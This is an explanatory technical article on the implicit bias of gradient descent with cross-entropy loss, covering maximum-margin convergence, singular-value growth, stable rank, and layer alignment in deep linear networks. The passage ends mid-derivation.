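# The implicit bias of gradient descent on cross-entropy loss: how singular values grow and how weights align with features

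## What are implicit bias, margin and alignment?

Implicit bias is a training algorithm's tendency to reach some solutions rather than others that fit the training data equally well, even though no term in the loss favors them. A neural network usually has far more adjustable numbers (weights) than training examples, so many settings of the weights classify every example correctly. Those settings can behave very differently on new data. Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, and ends up near some of these settings and far from others.

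When a model can classify its training data perfectly, cross-entropy loss makes its weights keep growing for as long as training continues. Because the weights never converge, we study the direction in which they grow instead of where they end up.

### Cross-entropy and the missing minimum

A classifier for $K$ classes computes $K$ raw scores for an input, the logits $z_1,\dots,z_K$. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

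$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}.$$

Cross-entropy loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class $y$. Dividing top and bottom of the softmax by $e^{z_y}$ puts it in a more useful form:

$$-\log p_y = \log\Big(1+\sum_{j\neq y} e^{-(z_y-z_j)}\Big).$$

So the loss on each example depends only on the leads $z_y - z_j$ of the correct class over the others. The training loss is the sum of these losses over all examples.

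With two classes there is a single lead $m$, and the loss is $\log(1+e^{-m})$, the logistic loss. Suppose the logits are a linear function of the weights, and the current weights classify an example correctly with a lead of 2. The loss on that example is about 0.127. Doubling the weights doubles the lead to 4, and the loss drops to 0.018. Doubling them again reduces it to 0.0003. The loss keeps falling as the weights grow but never reaches zero. If the example is instead misclassified with a lead of −2, doubling the weights raises its loss from 2.13 to 4.02. Scaling up the weights therefore lowers the loss on every example only if all of them are classified correctly.

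Data are separable when some setting of the model classifies all of them correctly. On separable data, no correct linear classifier can be a minimum, since doubling its weights always lowers the loss. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) show in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that, for two classes, a linear classifier that makes mistakes can't be a minimum either. If a weight vector $w_*$ separates the data, its inner product with the gradient of the loss at any point $w$ is a sum of strictly negative terms, one per example, so the gradient is not zero at any finite $w$. Gradient descent with a small enough step still makes the gradient converge to zero, so the weights must grow to infinity.

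Squared loss, by contrast, measures how far each output is from a target number. Doubling an output that already matches overshoots the target, and finite minimisers exist. Many well-known theorems on implicit bias concern squared loss and do not automatically apply to cross-entropy.

### The gradient of a linear layer

Let $H$ be a matrix whose $n$ columns are the feature vectors of the $n$ training examples, and let $W$ be a weight matrix with one row per class. The logits are $Z = WH$. Let $P$ be the matrix of predicted probabilities, obtained by applying softmax to each column of $Z$, and let $Y$ be the matrix of one-hot labels, where each column has a 1 in the row of the correct class and 0 elsewhere.

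For one example the loss is $-z_y + \log\sum_j e^{z_j}$. Its derivative with respect to $z_k$ is $p_k$, minus 1 if $k$ is the correct class. Since $z_k$ is the inner product of the $k$-th row of $W$ with the feature vector $h$, the derivative with respect to that row is the same number times $h$. Summing over examples gives

$$\nabla_W \mathcal{L} = (P-Y)H^\top.$$

Gradient descent replaces $W$ by $W - \eta\,\nabla_W\mathcal{L}$ at each step, where $\eta$ is the step size. Most proofs work instead with gradient flow, which is gradient descent in the limit of infinitely small steps:

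$$\frac{dW}{dt} = -\nabla_W\mathcal{L} = (Y-P)H^\top.$$

*Diagonalizing the Softmax* (Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis, 2025) starts from this equation and its counterpart for $H$, because the features are trained along with the weights. Gradient flow is simpler to analyze because it has no step size, but it therefore leaves out the effects of step size in real training.

Two facts follow from the formula almost at once. Every update lies in the span of the features: each row of $(Y-P)H^\top$ is a weighted sum of the columns of $H$. If the features stay fixed, any part of $W$ that is perpendicular to all of them keeps its initial value forever. In a deep network the features move too, so the statement holds only step by step. (The columns of $Y-P$ also sum to zero, so training never changes the sum of the rows of $W$. With $K$ classes there are really only $K-1$ directions in logit space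 to learn.)

The other fact is that, as the weights grow, the examples with the smallest lead soon supply almost the whole update. Each example contributes to the gradient in proportion to the probability that the model gives to the wrong classes, and this probability falls exponentially with the lead. In a two-class problem, for instance, two examples with leads of 2 and 4 have error probabilities of 0.119 and 0.018, a ratio of about 7. Doubling the weights raises the ratio to 54, and doubling them again raises it to nearly 3,000.

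The same exponential slows training. *Implicit bias of Normalized Steepest Descent in Multiclass Classification* (Fan, Schmidt and Thrampoulidis, 2025) shows that, for $K$ classes and separable data, the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries lies between two fixed multiples of the average error probability, so steps get smaller as predictions improve.

### Singular values and stable rank

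Any matrix $W$ has a singular value decomposition

$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge 0.$$

The $v_i$ are perpendicular unit vectors in the input space, and the $u_i$ are perpendicular unit vectors in the output space. The matrix maps each $v_i$ to $\sigma_i u_i$, so the singular value $\sigma_i$ is the factor by which it stretches $v_i$. The spectral norm $\|W\|_2$ is the largest of these factors, $\sigma_1$. The Frobenius norm $\|W\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which equals $\sqrt{\sum_i\sigma_i^2}$.

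Take

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 2\\ 1 & -1\end{pmatrix}.$$

It sends $(1,1)$ to $(4,0)$ and $(1,-1)$ to $(0,2)$. Both inputs have length $\sqrt2$, so the singular values are $4/\sqrt2\approx 2.83$ and $2/\sqrt2\approx 1.41$. Their squares, 8 and 2, add up to 10, as do the squared entries of the matrix.

The stable rank is $\|W\|_F^2/\|W\|_2^2$, here $10/8 = 1.25$. It changes smoothly with the matrix entries, whereas a tiny change in them can alter the ordinary rank, which counts the non-zero singular values. *Stable Rank and Intrinsic Dimension of Real and Complex Matrices* (Ipsen and Saibaba, 2024) explains that the stable rank of any non-zero matrix lies between 1 and its ordinary rank. It equals 1 when the ordinary rank is 1, and equals the ordinary rank when all the non-zero singular values are equal. If each singular value is half the previous one, the stable rank is at most 4/3, however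 many there are.

Multiplying a whole matrix by a constant doesn't change its stable rank, so the norm can grow while the stable rank stays the same. The stable rank changes only when some singular values grow by a larger factor than others. If we multiply the top row of $A$ by 10 and the bottom row by 3, both singular values grow and the ordinary rank is still 2, but the stable rank drops from 1.25 to about 1.02. A weight matrix can therefore approach rank one in this relative sense without losing anything it had learned in the weaker direction.

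### Margin, homogeneity and KKT points

The margin of a classifier on a training set is its smallest lead. Write $\theta$ for all the weights of the network together and $z_k(\theta;x)$ for its logits on input $x$. Then

$$q_{\min}(\theta) = \min_i\Big(z_{y_i}(\theta;x_i) - \max_{j\neq y_i} z_j(\theta;x_i)\Big).$$

This number is positive exactly when the network gets every training example right. On its own it is a poor measure of quality, because scaling up the weights can raise it.

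To remove the effect of scale one has to know how the output responds to it. A network is homogeneous of order $L$ if multiplying all its weights by a positive number $c$ multiplies its output by $c^L$:

$$z_k(c\,\theta;x) = c^L z_k(\theta;x).$$

A linear classifier has $L=1$. A fully connected network with ReLU activations (which replace negative values by zero) and no bias terms has $L$ equal to its number of layers, so doubling every weight in a three-layer network multiplies the logits by 8. Bias terms generally break the property, and so do skip connections, which carry a layer's input around it. Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, accordingly define the normalised margin as

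$$\bar\gamma(\theta) = \frac{q_{\min}(\theta)}{\|\theta\|^L},$$

where $\|\theta\|$ is the square root of the sum of all squared weights. It depends only on the direction $\theta/\|\theta\|$.

Other authors use "margin" for the distance from a training point to the decision boundary. For a linear classifier with two classes, the two definitions agree up to a constant factor. For a deep network, the two quantities may not be proportional, but Lyu and Li note that dividing the normalised margin by a constant that bounds how fast the output can change with the input still gives a lower bound on the distance.

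Maximising the normalised margin is the same task as finding the smallest weights that give every example a lead of at least 1:

$$\min_\theta \tfrac12\|\theta\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad z_{y_i}(\theta;x_i)-z_j(\theta;x_i)\ge 1 \ \text{ for all } i \text{ and all } j\ne y_i.$$

This is because weights in a direction with normalised margin $\bar\gamma$ meet the constraints once their norm reaches $\bar\gamma^{-1/L}$, which decreases as $\bar\gamma$ grows.

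A KKT point (after Karush, Kuhn and Tucker) is a point that meets the first-order conditions for an optimum of such a constrained problem. In this case the conditions are that the constraints hold and that there are multipliers $\lambda_{ij}\ge 0$ with

$$\theta = \sum_i\sum_{j\neq y_i}\lambda_{ij}\,\nabla_\theta\big(z_{y_i}(\theta;x_i)-z_j(\theta;x_i)\big),$$

where $\lambda_{ij}$ is zero unless the corresponding lead is exactly 1. (For ReLU networks a generalised gradient stands in at the kinks.) In plain words, the weight vector is a non-negative combination of the directions that would raise the smallest leads, and no other example contributes. That resembles the late-training gradient, in which the examples with the smallest lead supply nearly everything, and the resemblance is the intuitive reason to expect KKT points at the end of training.

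A KKT point is the global optimum for linear models, but the constraints for deep networks are not convex, so a KKT point may be only a local optimum or even a saddle, where some small change of direction would increase the margin.

### Norm growth, convergence and optimality

Summaries of this literature often compress three separate claims into "gradient descent maximises the margin".

The weakest claim is that the norm grows without limit. Lyu and Li prove it for homogeneous networks with cross-entropy loss, provided that the total training loss falls below $\log 2$ at some point. (A misclassified example has a loss of at least $\log 2$, so this condition guarantees perfect training accuracy.) Their theorem covers gradient flow, and also gradient descent if the network is smooth enough, which ReLU networks are not.

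Soudry and colleagues observed weight growth in a convolutional network they trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes. The norm of the network's last layer rose from 13.6 after 50 passes through the data to 27.5 after 4,000. Over the same period, the loss on held-out images rose from 0.52 to 1.18, while the error rate on them fell from 12.4% to 8.9%. The loss can rise while the error rate falls because the error rate depends only on the direction of the weights, while the loss also depends on their size. Larger weights make the network assign higher probabilities to the wrong classes on images it still misclassifies, which increases the loss.

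Even if the norm $\|\theta\|$ grows to infinity, the direction $\theta/\|\theta\|$ may not converge to a single limit. Lyu and Li construct a smooth homogeneous function on which gradient flow diverges to infinity while its direction circles forever. In *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning*, Ji and Telgarsky (2020) prove that the direction converges for homogeneous networks built from the usual components, such as linear, convolutional, ReLU and max-pooling layers. Their proof covers binary classification with the logistic or exponential loss, and assumes that gradient flow starts from perfect training accuracy.

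The limiting direction is also claimed to be optimal, in a sense that depends on the model. For linear classifiers, it is the maximum-margin direction. For homogeneous networks, Lyu and Li prove that any limit is the direction of a KKT point, and they add that it is easy to construct cases in which gradient descent does not reach the largest normalised margin. Garrod and colleagues object that such results do not identify which KKT point training reaches. This objection seems fair, because two KKT points of the same problem can be quite different classifiers.

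All three claims are about the limit of infinite training time. In *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026) study about the smallest nonlinear case, a network with two ReLU neurons trained with the exponential loss on two points, at −1 and +1. Gradient descent moves the decision boundary toward the midpoint, where the margin is largest. But from almost every initialization, the boundary's distance from the midpoint shrinks only like $1/\ln t$ after $t$ steps, so halving the distance left after a thousand steps takes about a million steps.

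### Layer alignment and weight-feature alignment

The word "alignment" has several meanings in this field, and two of them matter for singular values.

Two consecutive layers are aligned when the top output direction $u_1$ of the first weight matrix matches the top input direction $v_1$ of the second, so that the second layer stretches most what the first layer stretched most. Suppose both layers are diagonal matrices with entries 10 and 1. Their product has entries 100 and 1, and a stable rank of 1.0001. If we swap the entries of one layer, each layer still has a stable rank of 1.01, but the product has entries 10 and 10 and a stable rank of 2. Low stable rank in every layer therefore makes the whole network close to rank one only if the layers are also aligned.

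Weight-feature alignment is a relation between a weight matrix and the data passing through it. It holds when the singular vectors of the matrix match the main directions of the activations at that layer, or of the gradients that training sends back to it. The gradient formula gives some reason to expect it. Decompose the features as $H=\sum_i s_i a_i b_i^\top$, where $a_i$ is a direction in feature space and $b_i$ is its pattern across the examples. The update becomes

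$$(Y-P)H^\top = \sum_i s_i\,\big[(Y-P)\,b_i\big]\,a_i^\top,$$

so the weights grow along a feature direction in proportion to its strength $s_i$ and to how well its pattern matches the current errors.

Both factors matter, and a strong direction can get no weight at all. Suppose one class has examples at $(10,1)$ and $(-10,1)$, and the other has examples at $(10,-1)$ and $(-10,-1)$. The main direction of these features is horizontal, but it carries no information about the class. Starting from zero, gradient descent puts all its weight on the vertical direction. A deep linear network could have perfectly aligned layers on these data while its first layer gave no weight to the strongest feature direction.

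Ji and Telgarsky use "alignment" for another relation, between the gradient and the weights. They prove that, if the network's gradients vary smoothly enough, the negative gradient of the loss ends up pointing the same way as the vector of all the network's weights. This result alone does not determine the singular vectors of any single layer.

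## Why does a linear classifier drift towards the maximum-margin direction?

When gradient descent trains a linear classifier on two separable classes, the weight vector ends up pointing in the same direction wherever it starts. Soudry and colleagues prove that this is the direction of the hard-margin support vector machine (SVM), an older method that solves explicitly for the separating boundary farthest from the nearest training examples.

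To state the theorem, label the two classes $+1$ and $-1$ and multiply each input by its label. Call the result $x_i$. A weight vector $w$ then classifies example $i$ correctly exactly when its lead $w^\top x_i$ is positive, and the training loss is $\mathcal L(w)=\sum_i \ell(w^\top x_i)$. The theorem assumes that:

- the data are separable, so some $w_*$ gives every example a positive lead;
- $\ell$ is positive, decreases to zero, and has a slope that changes at a rate of at most $\beta$ (1/4 for the logistic loss);
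- $-\ell'(u)$ has an exponential tail, meaning that for large $u$ it differs from $e^{-u}$ only by a factor that itself approaches 1 exponentially fast.

Let $\sigma_{\max}$ be the largest singular value of the matrix whose columns are the $x_i$. For any starting point and any fixed step size below $2/(\beta\sigma_{\max}^2)$, gradient descent then follows

$$w(t)=\hat w\,\log t+\rho(t),\qquad \hat w=\arg\min_w\|w\|^2\ \text{ subject to }\ w^\top x_i\ge 1\ \text{ for all } i.$$

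The vector $\hat w$ is the SVM solution. The remainder $\rho(t)$ stays bounded for almost every dataset, and in the exceptional cases it grows no faster than $\log\log t$. Since $\log t$ grows faster than the remainder in either case, $w(t)/\|w(t)\|$ converges to $\hat w/\|\hat w\|$.

### How the proof works

We saw that the gradient tends to zero, so its inner product with $w_*$ does too. This inner product is a sum of terms of the same sign, one per example, so each term must also tend to zero. Since $-\ell'$ tends to zero only as the lead goes to infinity, every lead grows without limit and the loss tends to zero.

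Suppose the direction of $w$ converges, so that $w\approx g(t)\,v$, where $g(t)$ grows to infinity and $v$ is a fixed vector scaled so that its smallest lead is 1. When the loss has an exponential tail, an example on which $v$ has a lead of $m$ contributes to the gradient with weight $e^{-g(t)m}$. Eventually, only the examples with the smallest lead, called the support vectors, contribute significantly to the gradient.

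The weights are the starting point plus the sum of all updates, and the starting point becomes negligible as the norm grows. So $v$ must be a non-negative combination of support vectors:

$$v=\sum_i\alpha_i x_i,\qquad \alpha_i\ge 0,\qquad \alpha_i=0\ \text{ unless }\ v^\top x_i=1.$$

These are the KKT conditions of the SVM problem. That problem is convex and has a single solution, so $v=\hat w$.

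The updates along $\hat w$ have size about $e^{-g}$, so $g$ grows at a rate proportional to $e^{-g}$, which gives $g\approx\log t$. A support vector therefore contributes about $1/t$ to the update at step $t$, and the sum of these contributions grows without bound. An example on which $\hat w$ has a lead of 2 contributes about $1/t^2$, and its total contribution over all of training is finite. Together, the examples away from the margin can therefore shift the weights by only a bounded amount.

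This sketch assumed that the direction converges, but the full proof does not need that assumption. Soudry and colleagues subtract $\hat w\log t$ and a constant vector from $w(t)$. They show that, except on degenerate datasets, which need extra work, the squared length of the remainder grows at each step by at most a multiple of $t^{-\nu}$ with $\nu>1$. These increases have a finite sum, so the remainder stays bounded. They are so small because $\hat w\log t$ moves by about $\hat w/t$ per step, which cancels the main part of the gradient.

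The step size and the starting point affect only the remainder $\rho(t)$. If the support vectors span the data, then for almost every dataset $\rho(t)$ converges to a vector $\tilde w$ that satisfies $\eta\,e^{-x_i^\top\tilde w}=\alpha_i$ for every support vector $x_i$.

An intercept can be added to the classifier by appending a constant 1 to each input. The theorem still holds, but the minimised norm then includes the intercept, so the boundary generally differs from that of the usual SVM, which does not penalise the intercept.

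### A two-point example

Take two examples whose label-multiplied inputs are $(1,0)$ and $(0,\tfrac12)$. Each has its own feature, and the second feature is half as strong. With the exponential loss summed over both, the loss is $e^{-w_1}+e^{-w_2/2}$, and gradient flow gives

$$\frac{dw_1}{dt}=e^{-w_1},\qquad \frac{dw_2}{dt}=\tfrac12\,e^{-w_2/2}.$$

Starting from zero, the solution is $w_1=\ln(1+t)$ and $w_2=2\ln(1+t/4)$.

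The SVM constraints are $w_1\ge1$ and $w_2/2\ge1$, so $\hat w=(1,2)$ and the maximum-margin ratio $w_2/w_1$ is 2. The largest possible normalised margin is $1/\sqrt5\approx0.447$.

| Time $t$ | Loss | $w_2/w_1$ | Angle to $\hat w$ | Normalised margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 2 | 0.5 | 36.9° | 0.224 |
| 8 | 0.44 | 1 | 18.4° | 0.354 |
| 100 | 0.048 | 1.41 | 8.7° | 0.408 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000005 | 1.80 | 2.5° | 0.437 |

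At the start, the strong feature's weight $w_1$ grows twice as fast as the weak feature's weight $w_2$, because the gradient is proportional to the size of the input. The first example's lead soon becomes the larger one, which reduces that example's share of the gradient. Late in training, both leads grow at the same rate, like $\ln t$. The lead on the second example is only half of $w_2$, so $w_2$ has to grow twice as fast as $w_1$, and the weak feature ends up with more weight.

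For large $t$, $w_2$ is about $2\ln t-2\ln4$, so the remainder here is about $-2\ln4$. This constant matters less as $\ln t$ grows, but $\ln t$ grows slowly. The ratio $w_2/\ln t$ reaches 1.9 at about $t=10^{12}$ and 1.99 at about $t=10^{120}$.

### Rates of convergence

In general, the loss falls like $1/t$, while the normalised margin approaches its maximum only like $1/\log t$. Soudry and colleagues show by an example that these rates are tight. Getting close to the maximum-margin direction may require training until the loss is exponentially small, which is one reason to continue after the training error reaches zero. The theorem also implies that if $\hat w$ misclassifies even one held-out example, the linear classifier's held-out logistic loss grows at least in proportion to $\log t$. The same kind of rise in held-out loss was seen on CIFAR-10.

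The published rates for the direction look inconsistent until one checks what they measure. For two unit vectors $u$ and $\hat u$,

$$\|u-\hat u\|^2=2\,(1-\cos\angle(u,\hat u)).$$

A distance of order $1/\log t$ is therefore equivalent to a cosine gap, $1-\cos$, of order $1/\log^2 t$. Soudry and colleagues prove both rates for almost every dataset, with an extra factor of $\log\log t$ in the distance for the exceptions. Ji and Telgarsky (2018), in *Risk and parameter convergence of logistic regression*, give a rate of $\log\log t/\log t$ for the squared distance. This is much weaker than Soudry and colleagues' bound for the exceptions, which has the same form, because it guarantees only that the distance itself falls as the square root of that rate. In the two-point example, the distance falls from 0.152 at $t=100$ to 0.044 at $t=1{,}000{,}000$, and the cosine gap falls from 0.0116 to 0.00095.

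Convergence is slow mostly because the gradients vanish. In the example, the error in direction is roughly inversely proportional to the norm, and the norm grows slowly because the steps keep shrinking. Dividing each step by the size of the gradient stops the steps from shrinking with it. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Nacson, Lee and colleagues, 2018) proved that such normalised steps, with a suitable schedule, close the margin gap at a rate of $\log t/\sqrt t$ for the exponential loss. Later work improved this to $1/t$, and to $\log t/t^2$ for accelerated methods, according to *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (2026). Large fixed steps also change the path, and optimisers such as Adam can change the limiting direction.

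### The early phase

Asymptotic rates describe the end of training and give little information about the first thousand steps. In simulations the direction often swings most of the way towards $\hat w$ quickly and then crawls. Bao (2026), in *Non-asymptotic implicit bias of logistic regression at early-stage gradient descent dynamics*, tries to explain the quick part by separating the length $r$ of the weight vector from its direction $u$. Let $V=1-\cos\angle(u,\hat w)$, and use the exponential loss averaged over examples whose inputs have length at most 1. Under gradient flow,

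$$\frac{dV}{dt}=-\frac{\mathcal L}{r}\;\Big\langle \sum_i a_i x_i,\ \hat u-\langle u,\hat u\rangle u\Big\rangle,$$

where $\hat u$ is the unit vector along $\hat w$ and $a_i$ is the share of the total loss that comes from example $i$. The turning slows down both because the loss falls and because the vector gets longer. The loss is of order $1/t$ and the length is at most of order $\log t$. So as long as the inner product stays above some positive constant $\kappa$, $V$ falls at least as fast as a multiple of $\log\log t$ grows.

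The inner product cannot stay above $\kappa$ forever, or $V$ would eventually become negative. Bao guarantees a positive $\kappa$ only while the cosine is below a threshold that depends on the data. This threshold is at least the maximum margin $\gamma$, and about $\sqrt\gamma$ when the average of the $x_i$ has length near 1 and points almost along $\hat w$. Bao calls reaching a cosine in this range weak alignment. With $\gamma=0.1$, the threshold is at least 0.1 in general and about 0.32 on favourable data, where the angle is still more than 70 degrees.

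Bao gives the time needed to reach $V\le\delta$ as $O(\exp(\exp(-\delta)))$, with a lower bound of the same form, and contrasts it with a time of roughly $\exp(\delta^{-1/2})$ from the asymptotic theory. Since $\delta$ is positive, $\exp(\exp(-\delta))$ is never more than $e$, so the size of the bound depends on the hidden constants. The explicit bound contains the exponential of $\exp\big(2(V(0)-\delta)/(\kappa\gamma^2)\big)$, and the proof's $\kappa$ is at most $\gamma$. With $\gamma=0.2$, the bound on the time needed to lower $V$ by 0.1 has more than twenty billion digits.

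The analysis identifies what controls the turning speed, and it extends to the logistic loss and to gradient descent with small enough steps. It does not yet explain the speed seen in simulations. Bao acknowledges part of this gap, noting that the cosine in the simulations soon exceeds the proved threshold and that raising the threshold is an open problem. In the two-point example, weak alignment holds from the start, because the initial cosine is 0.8 and $\sqrt\gamma$ is 0.67.

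How common each kind of example is also matters early on. *Stochastic linear optimization never overfits with quadratically-bounded losses on general data* (2022) considers data in which typical examples have a large margin and rare ones a small margin. After ten steps, the bound on the error depends on the large margin of the typical examples, and the rare ones have hardly any influence yet. The same effect appears if we put 2,000 copies of the first example into the two-point dataset. The maximum-margin direction does not change, since copies add no new constraints. But $w_1$ becomes $\ln(1+2000t)$, and $w_2$ overtakes $w_1$ at about $t=32{,}000$ instead of $t=8$.

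### Why the tail of the loss matters

The 2,000 copies only delay convergence if the loss has an exponential tail, but they change the limiting direction if the tail is polynomial. Suppose the loss behaves like $1/u$ for large leads $u$, so that its slope falls like $1/u^2$. An example with twice the smallest lead then contributes a quarter as much as a support vector, however long training runs. In the original two-point example, $w_2/w_1$ tends to $2^{1/3}\approx1.26$ instead of 2, and with 2,000 copies of the first example it tends to 0.1.

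Ji, Dudík and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient descent follows the regularization path for general losses*, show how bad this can get for two classes. They compare gradient descent with the regularisation path, the curve traced by the lowest-loss weight vector of norm at most $B$ as $B$ grows. For any convex loss that strictly decreases to zero, and small enough steps, the two converge to the same direction whenever either converges to one. The path does not depend on the training algorithm, so it is easier to study. From it they derive that:

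- with an exponential tail, the direction is always the maximum-margin one;
- with a tail like $u^{-b}$, a direction exists, but on some datasets of $n$ examples its margin is only of order $n^{-1/(b+1)}$ while the maximum margin stays constant;
- with a specially built loss that keeps switching between $e^{-u}$ and $1/u$, the direction oscillates forever.

For $b=1$ and 10,000 examples, the margin in the polynomial case can thus be about a hundredth of the maximum margin $\hat\gamma$, up to a constant factor. If the direction converges, its margin is still at least $\hat\gamma^2/(2n)$ for any of these losses, provided the inputs have length at most 1.

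The maximum-margin limit does not require an exactly exponential tail. Nacson and colleagues extend it to losses whose slope falls faster than every negative power of $u$, under technical conditions that include convergence of the weights and gradients in direction. Their result also covers deep linear networks. Among these tails, the exponential gives a single-layer classifier the best rate for fixed steps, $1/\log t$. A lighter tail reduces the distant examples' contribution to the gradient sooner, but it also reduces the support vectors' contribution sooner, so the norm grows more slowly. If the slope falls like $e^{-u^2}$, for example, the guaranteed rate is only $1/\sqrt{\log t}$. Nacson and colleagues say they have no intuitive explanation for why the exponential is optimal.

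### Data that cannot be separated

Real datasets are often not linearly separable. Ji and Telgarsky analyse gradient descent on the logistic loss in this case by splitting the dataset into two parts. An example belongs to the separable part if some direction gives it a positive margin without giving any other example a negative one. Any direction that gives one of the remaining examples a positive margin gives another a negative margin, so scaling up the weights along it eventually increases the loss on these examples. That loss has a finite minimiser $\bar v$ in the subspace that the remaining examples span.

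Gradient descent eventually follows a ray $\bar v+r\bar u$, with $r$ growing like $\log t$. The unit vector $\bar u$ is the maximum-margin direction for the separable part of the data, among directions perpendicular to the subspace spanned by the rest. For example, take the label-multiplied inputs $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$. No $w_2$ classifies all of the last three correctly, and their total logistic loss is lowest at $w_2=\ln2$, which assigns a probability of 2/3 to the majority label. Only the first example depends on $w_1$, and its loss always falls as $w_1$ increases, so $w_1$ grows like $\ln t$. The direction of $w$ therefore tends to $(1,0)$, while the offset $w_2=\ln2$ remains.

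If the contradictory examples span the whole input space, the weights cannot grow without limit in any direction, so they converge to the ordinary finite solution of logistic regression. The maximum-margin theory then no longer applies. Whether it applies to a linear layer therefore depends on the layer's features, and when those features have few dimensions, a few mislabelled examples can be enough to make it fail.

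### More than two classes

With $K$ classes each class has its own weight vector $w_k$, which is a row of the matrix $W$, and $x_i$ is again the plain input. For cross-entropy with softmax, Soudry and colleagues show that small enough steps on almost all separable datasets lead to

$$w_k(t)=\hat w_k\log t+\rho_k(t)$$

with bounded remainders, where the $\hat w_k$ solve the $K$-class SVM:

$$\min\ \sum_k\|w_k\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad (w_{y_i}-w_k)^\top x_i\ge1\ \text{ for all } i \text{ and all } k\ne y_i.$$

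The sum is the squared Frobenius norm of $W$. The proof is the same as before, except that each pair of an example and a wrong class replaces a single example.

The multiclass theorem is less complete than the binary one, however. Both proofs use the constant vector $\tilde w$ that balances the step size against the multipliers $\alpha_i$. This vector provably exists for almost every two-class dataset, but the multiclass proof assumes that it exists, as Ravi, Scott and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Multiclass Data*. They conjecture that the assumption holds for almost every dataset, and they found that it held in tests on 2,000 synthetic datasets with two to six input dimensions and three to six classes. The assumption therefore looks safe in practice.

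Ravi and colleagues also widen the class of losses. They consider losses that depend only on the leads and treat all classes alike. Any such loss comes from one symmetric function $\psi$ of the $K-1$ leads, called its template. For cross-entropy the template is $\log(1+\sum_j e^{-u_j})$. They define an exponential tail by requiring, once all the leads are large, that

$$c\,\Big(1-\sum_j e^{-u_j}\Big)e^{-u_i}\ \le\ -\frac{\partial\psi}{\partial u_i}\ \le\ c\,e^{-u_i}.$$

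If the template is also convex, smooth, strictly decreasing and non-negative, gradient descent converges to the $K$-class SVM direction, subject to the same assumption about $\tilde w$. For example, the result covers the sum of a separate logistic loss for each wrong class. The binary theorem did not need convexity, and nobody has yet settled whether the multiclass theorem does. That paper also left open the effect of polynomial tails with more than two classes.

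These losses share a limiting direction but are not interchangeable. In *Multiclass Loss Geometry Matters for Generalization of Gradient Descent in Separable Classification*, Schliserman and Koren (2025) bound the expected loss on new data and find that the geometry of the template strongly affects how fast that loss falls.

The theorem applies to a neural network's last layer if the features it receives stop changing and are separable. For two classes, Soudry and colleagues also apply it to any single layer of a ReLU network, provided that all other layers are frozen, the loss goes to zero, and the ReLU units eventually stop switching on and off. Neither case covers ordinary training, in which all the layers change at once.

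For a single weight matrix, the theorem also implies that the singular values of $W(t)$ corresponding to the non-zero singular values of the SVM solution $\hat W$ all grow like $\log t$. The ratios between them converge because $W(t)/\|W(t)\|_F$ converges to a fixed matrix. With two classes, the stable rank of $W(t)$ tends to 1 because the two rows of $\hat W$ are exactly opposite, but with more classes it usually tends to a larger value.

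Suppose three classes have one example each, along three perpendicular axes, with lengths 1, 1 and 1/2. Solving the SVM gives $\hat W$ two non-zero singular values, $\sqrt3$ and 1, and a stable rank of 4/3. The larger one belongs to the direction that separates the third class from the other two, which lies mostly along the weakest feature. At the start of training from zero, this singular value is only 0.71 times the one that separates the two strong classes from each other. By the end, it is 1.73 times as large as the other.

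## Why do the layers of a deep linear network become rank one and line up?

A deep linear network multiplies its input by several weight matrices, with no nonlinearity between them. With $L$ layers it computes $W_L\cdots W_1x$. A single matrix could compute the same function, but depth still changes training because gradient descent adjusts each factor separately. In binary classification the last matrix $W_L$ is a single row, so the whole product is also a single row, which we write as $w^\top$. The lead on example $i$ is then $w^\top x_i$, where $x_i$ is again the input multiplied by its label.

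Ji and Telgarsky (2018), in *Gradient descent aligns the layers of deep linear networks*, prove that gradient flow on separable data has these effects:

- The training loss tends to zero, and the norm of every layer grows without limit.
- Every layer tends to rank one. The normalised matrix $W_k/\|W_k\|_F$ gets arbitrarily close to $u_kv_k^\top$, where $u_k$ and $v_k$ are its top output and input directions.
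- Adjacent layers align, meaning that $|\langle v_{k+1},u_k\rangle|\to1$.
- With the logistic or exponential loss, the direction of $w$ converges to the maximum-margin direction $\hat u$, and so does $v_1$, up to sign.

The first three effects hold for any loss that has a continuous, strictly negative slope, falls to zero for large leads and rises to infinity for large negative ones. A loss with a polynomial tail instead of an exponential one therefore also produces aligned rank-one layers, and only the direction of the product can differ.

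The theorem requires a starting point where the gradient is not zero and the average loss is no higher than that of a network that always outputs zero. Without the second condition, training can get stuck. For example, if a two-layer network with loss $e^{-\langle w_1,w_2\rangle}$ starts with $w_2=-w_1$, the two vectors stay opposite as they shrink to zero, and the loss never falls below 1.

The maximum-margin claim originally also required the support vectors to span the same space as the data, and it excluded a negligible set of datasets. In *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning*, Ji and Telgarsky remove both conditions and show that each normalised layer converges to a fixed rank-one matrix, whereas the earlier theorem allowed that matrix to keep changing direction. The newer theorem needs perfect training accuracy at the start, and the earlier one guarantees that training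 reaches it, so together they cover every separable binary dataset.

### What gradient flow conserves

Let $g$ be minus the gradient of the loss with respect to the product $w$. By the chain rule, gradient flow changes layer $k$ at the rate

$$\frac{dW_k}{dt}=(W_L\cdots W_{k+1})^\top g^\top (W_{k-1}\cdots W_1)^\top .$$

Multiply the equation for $W_{k+1}$ on the left by $W_{k+1}^\top$, and the equation for $W_k$ on the right by $W_k^\top$. Both right-hand sides become the same matrix, so

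$$W_{k+1}^\top\frac{dW_{k+1}}{dt}=\frac{dW_k}{dt}W_k^\top .$$

Adding the transpose to each side gives the derivatives of two Gram matrices, $W_{k+1}^\top W_{k+1}$ and $W_kW_k^\top$. They change at the same rate, so their difference never changes:

$$W_kW_k^\top-W_{k+1}^\top W_{k+1}=C_k .$$

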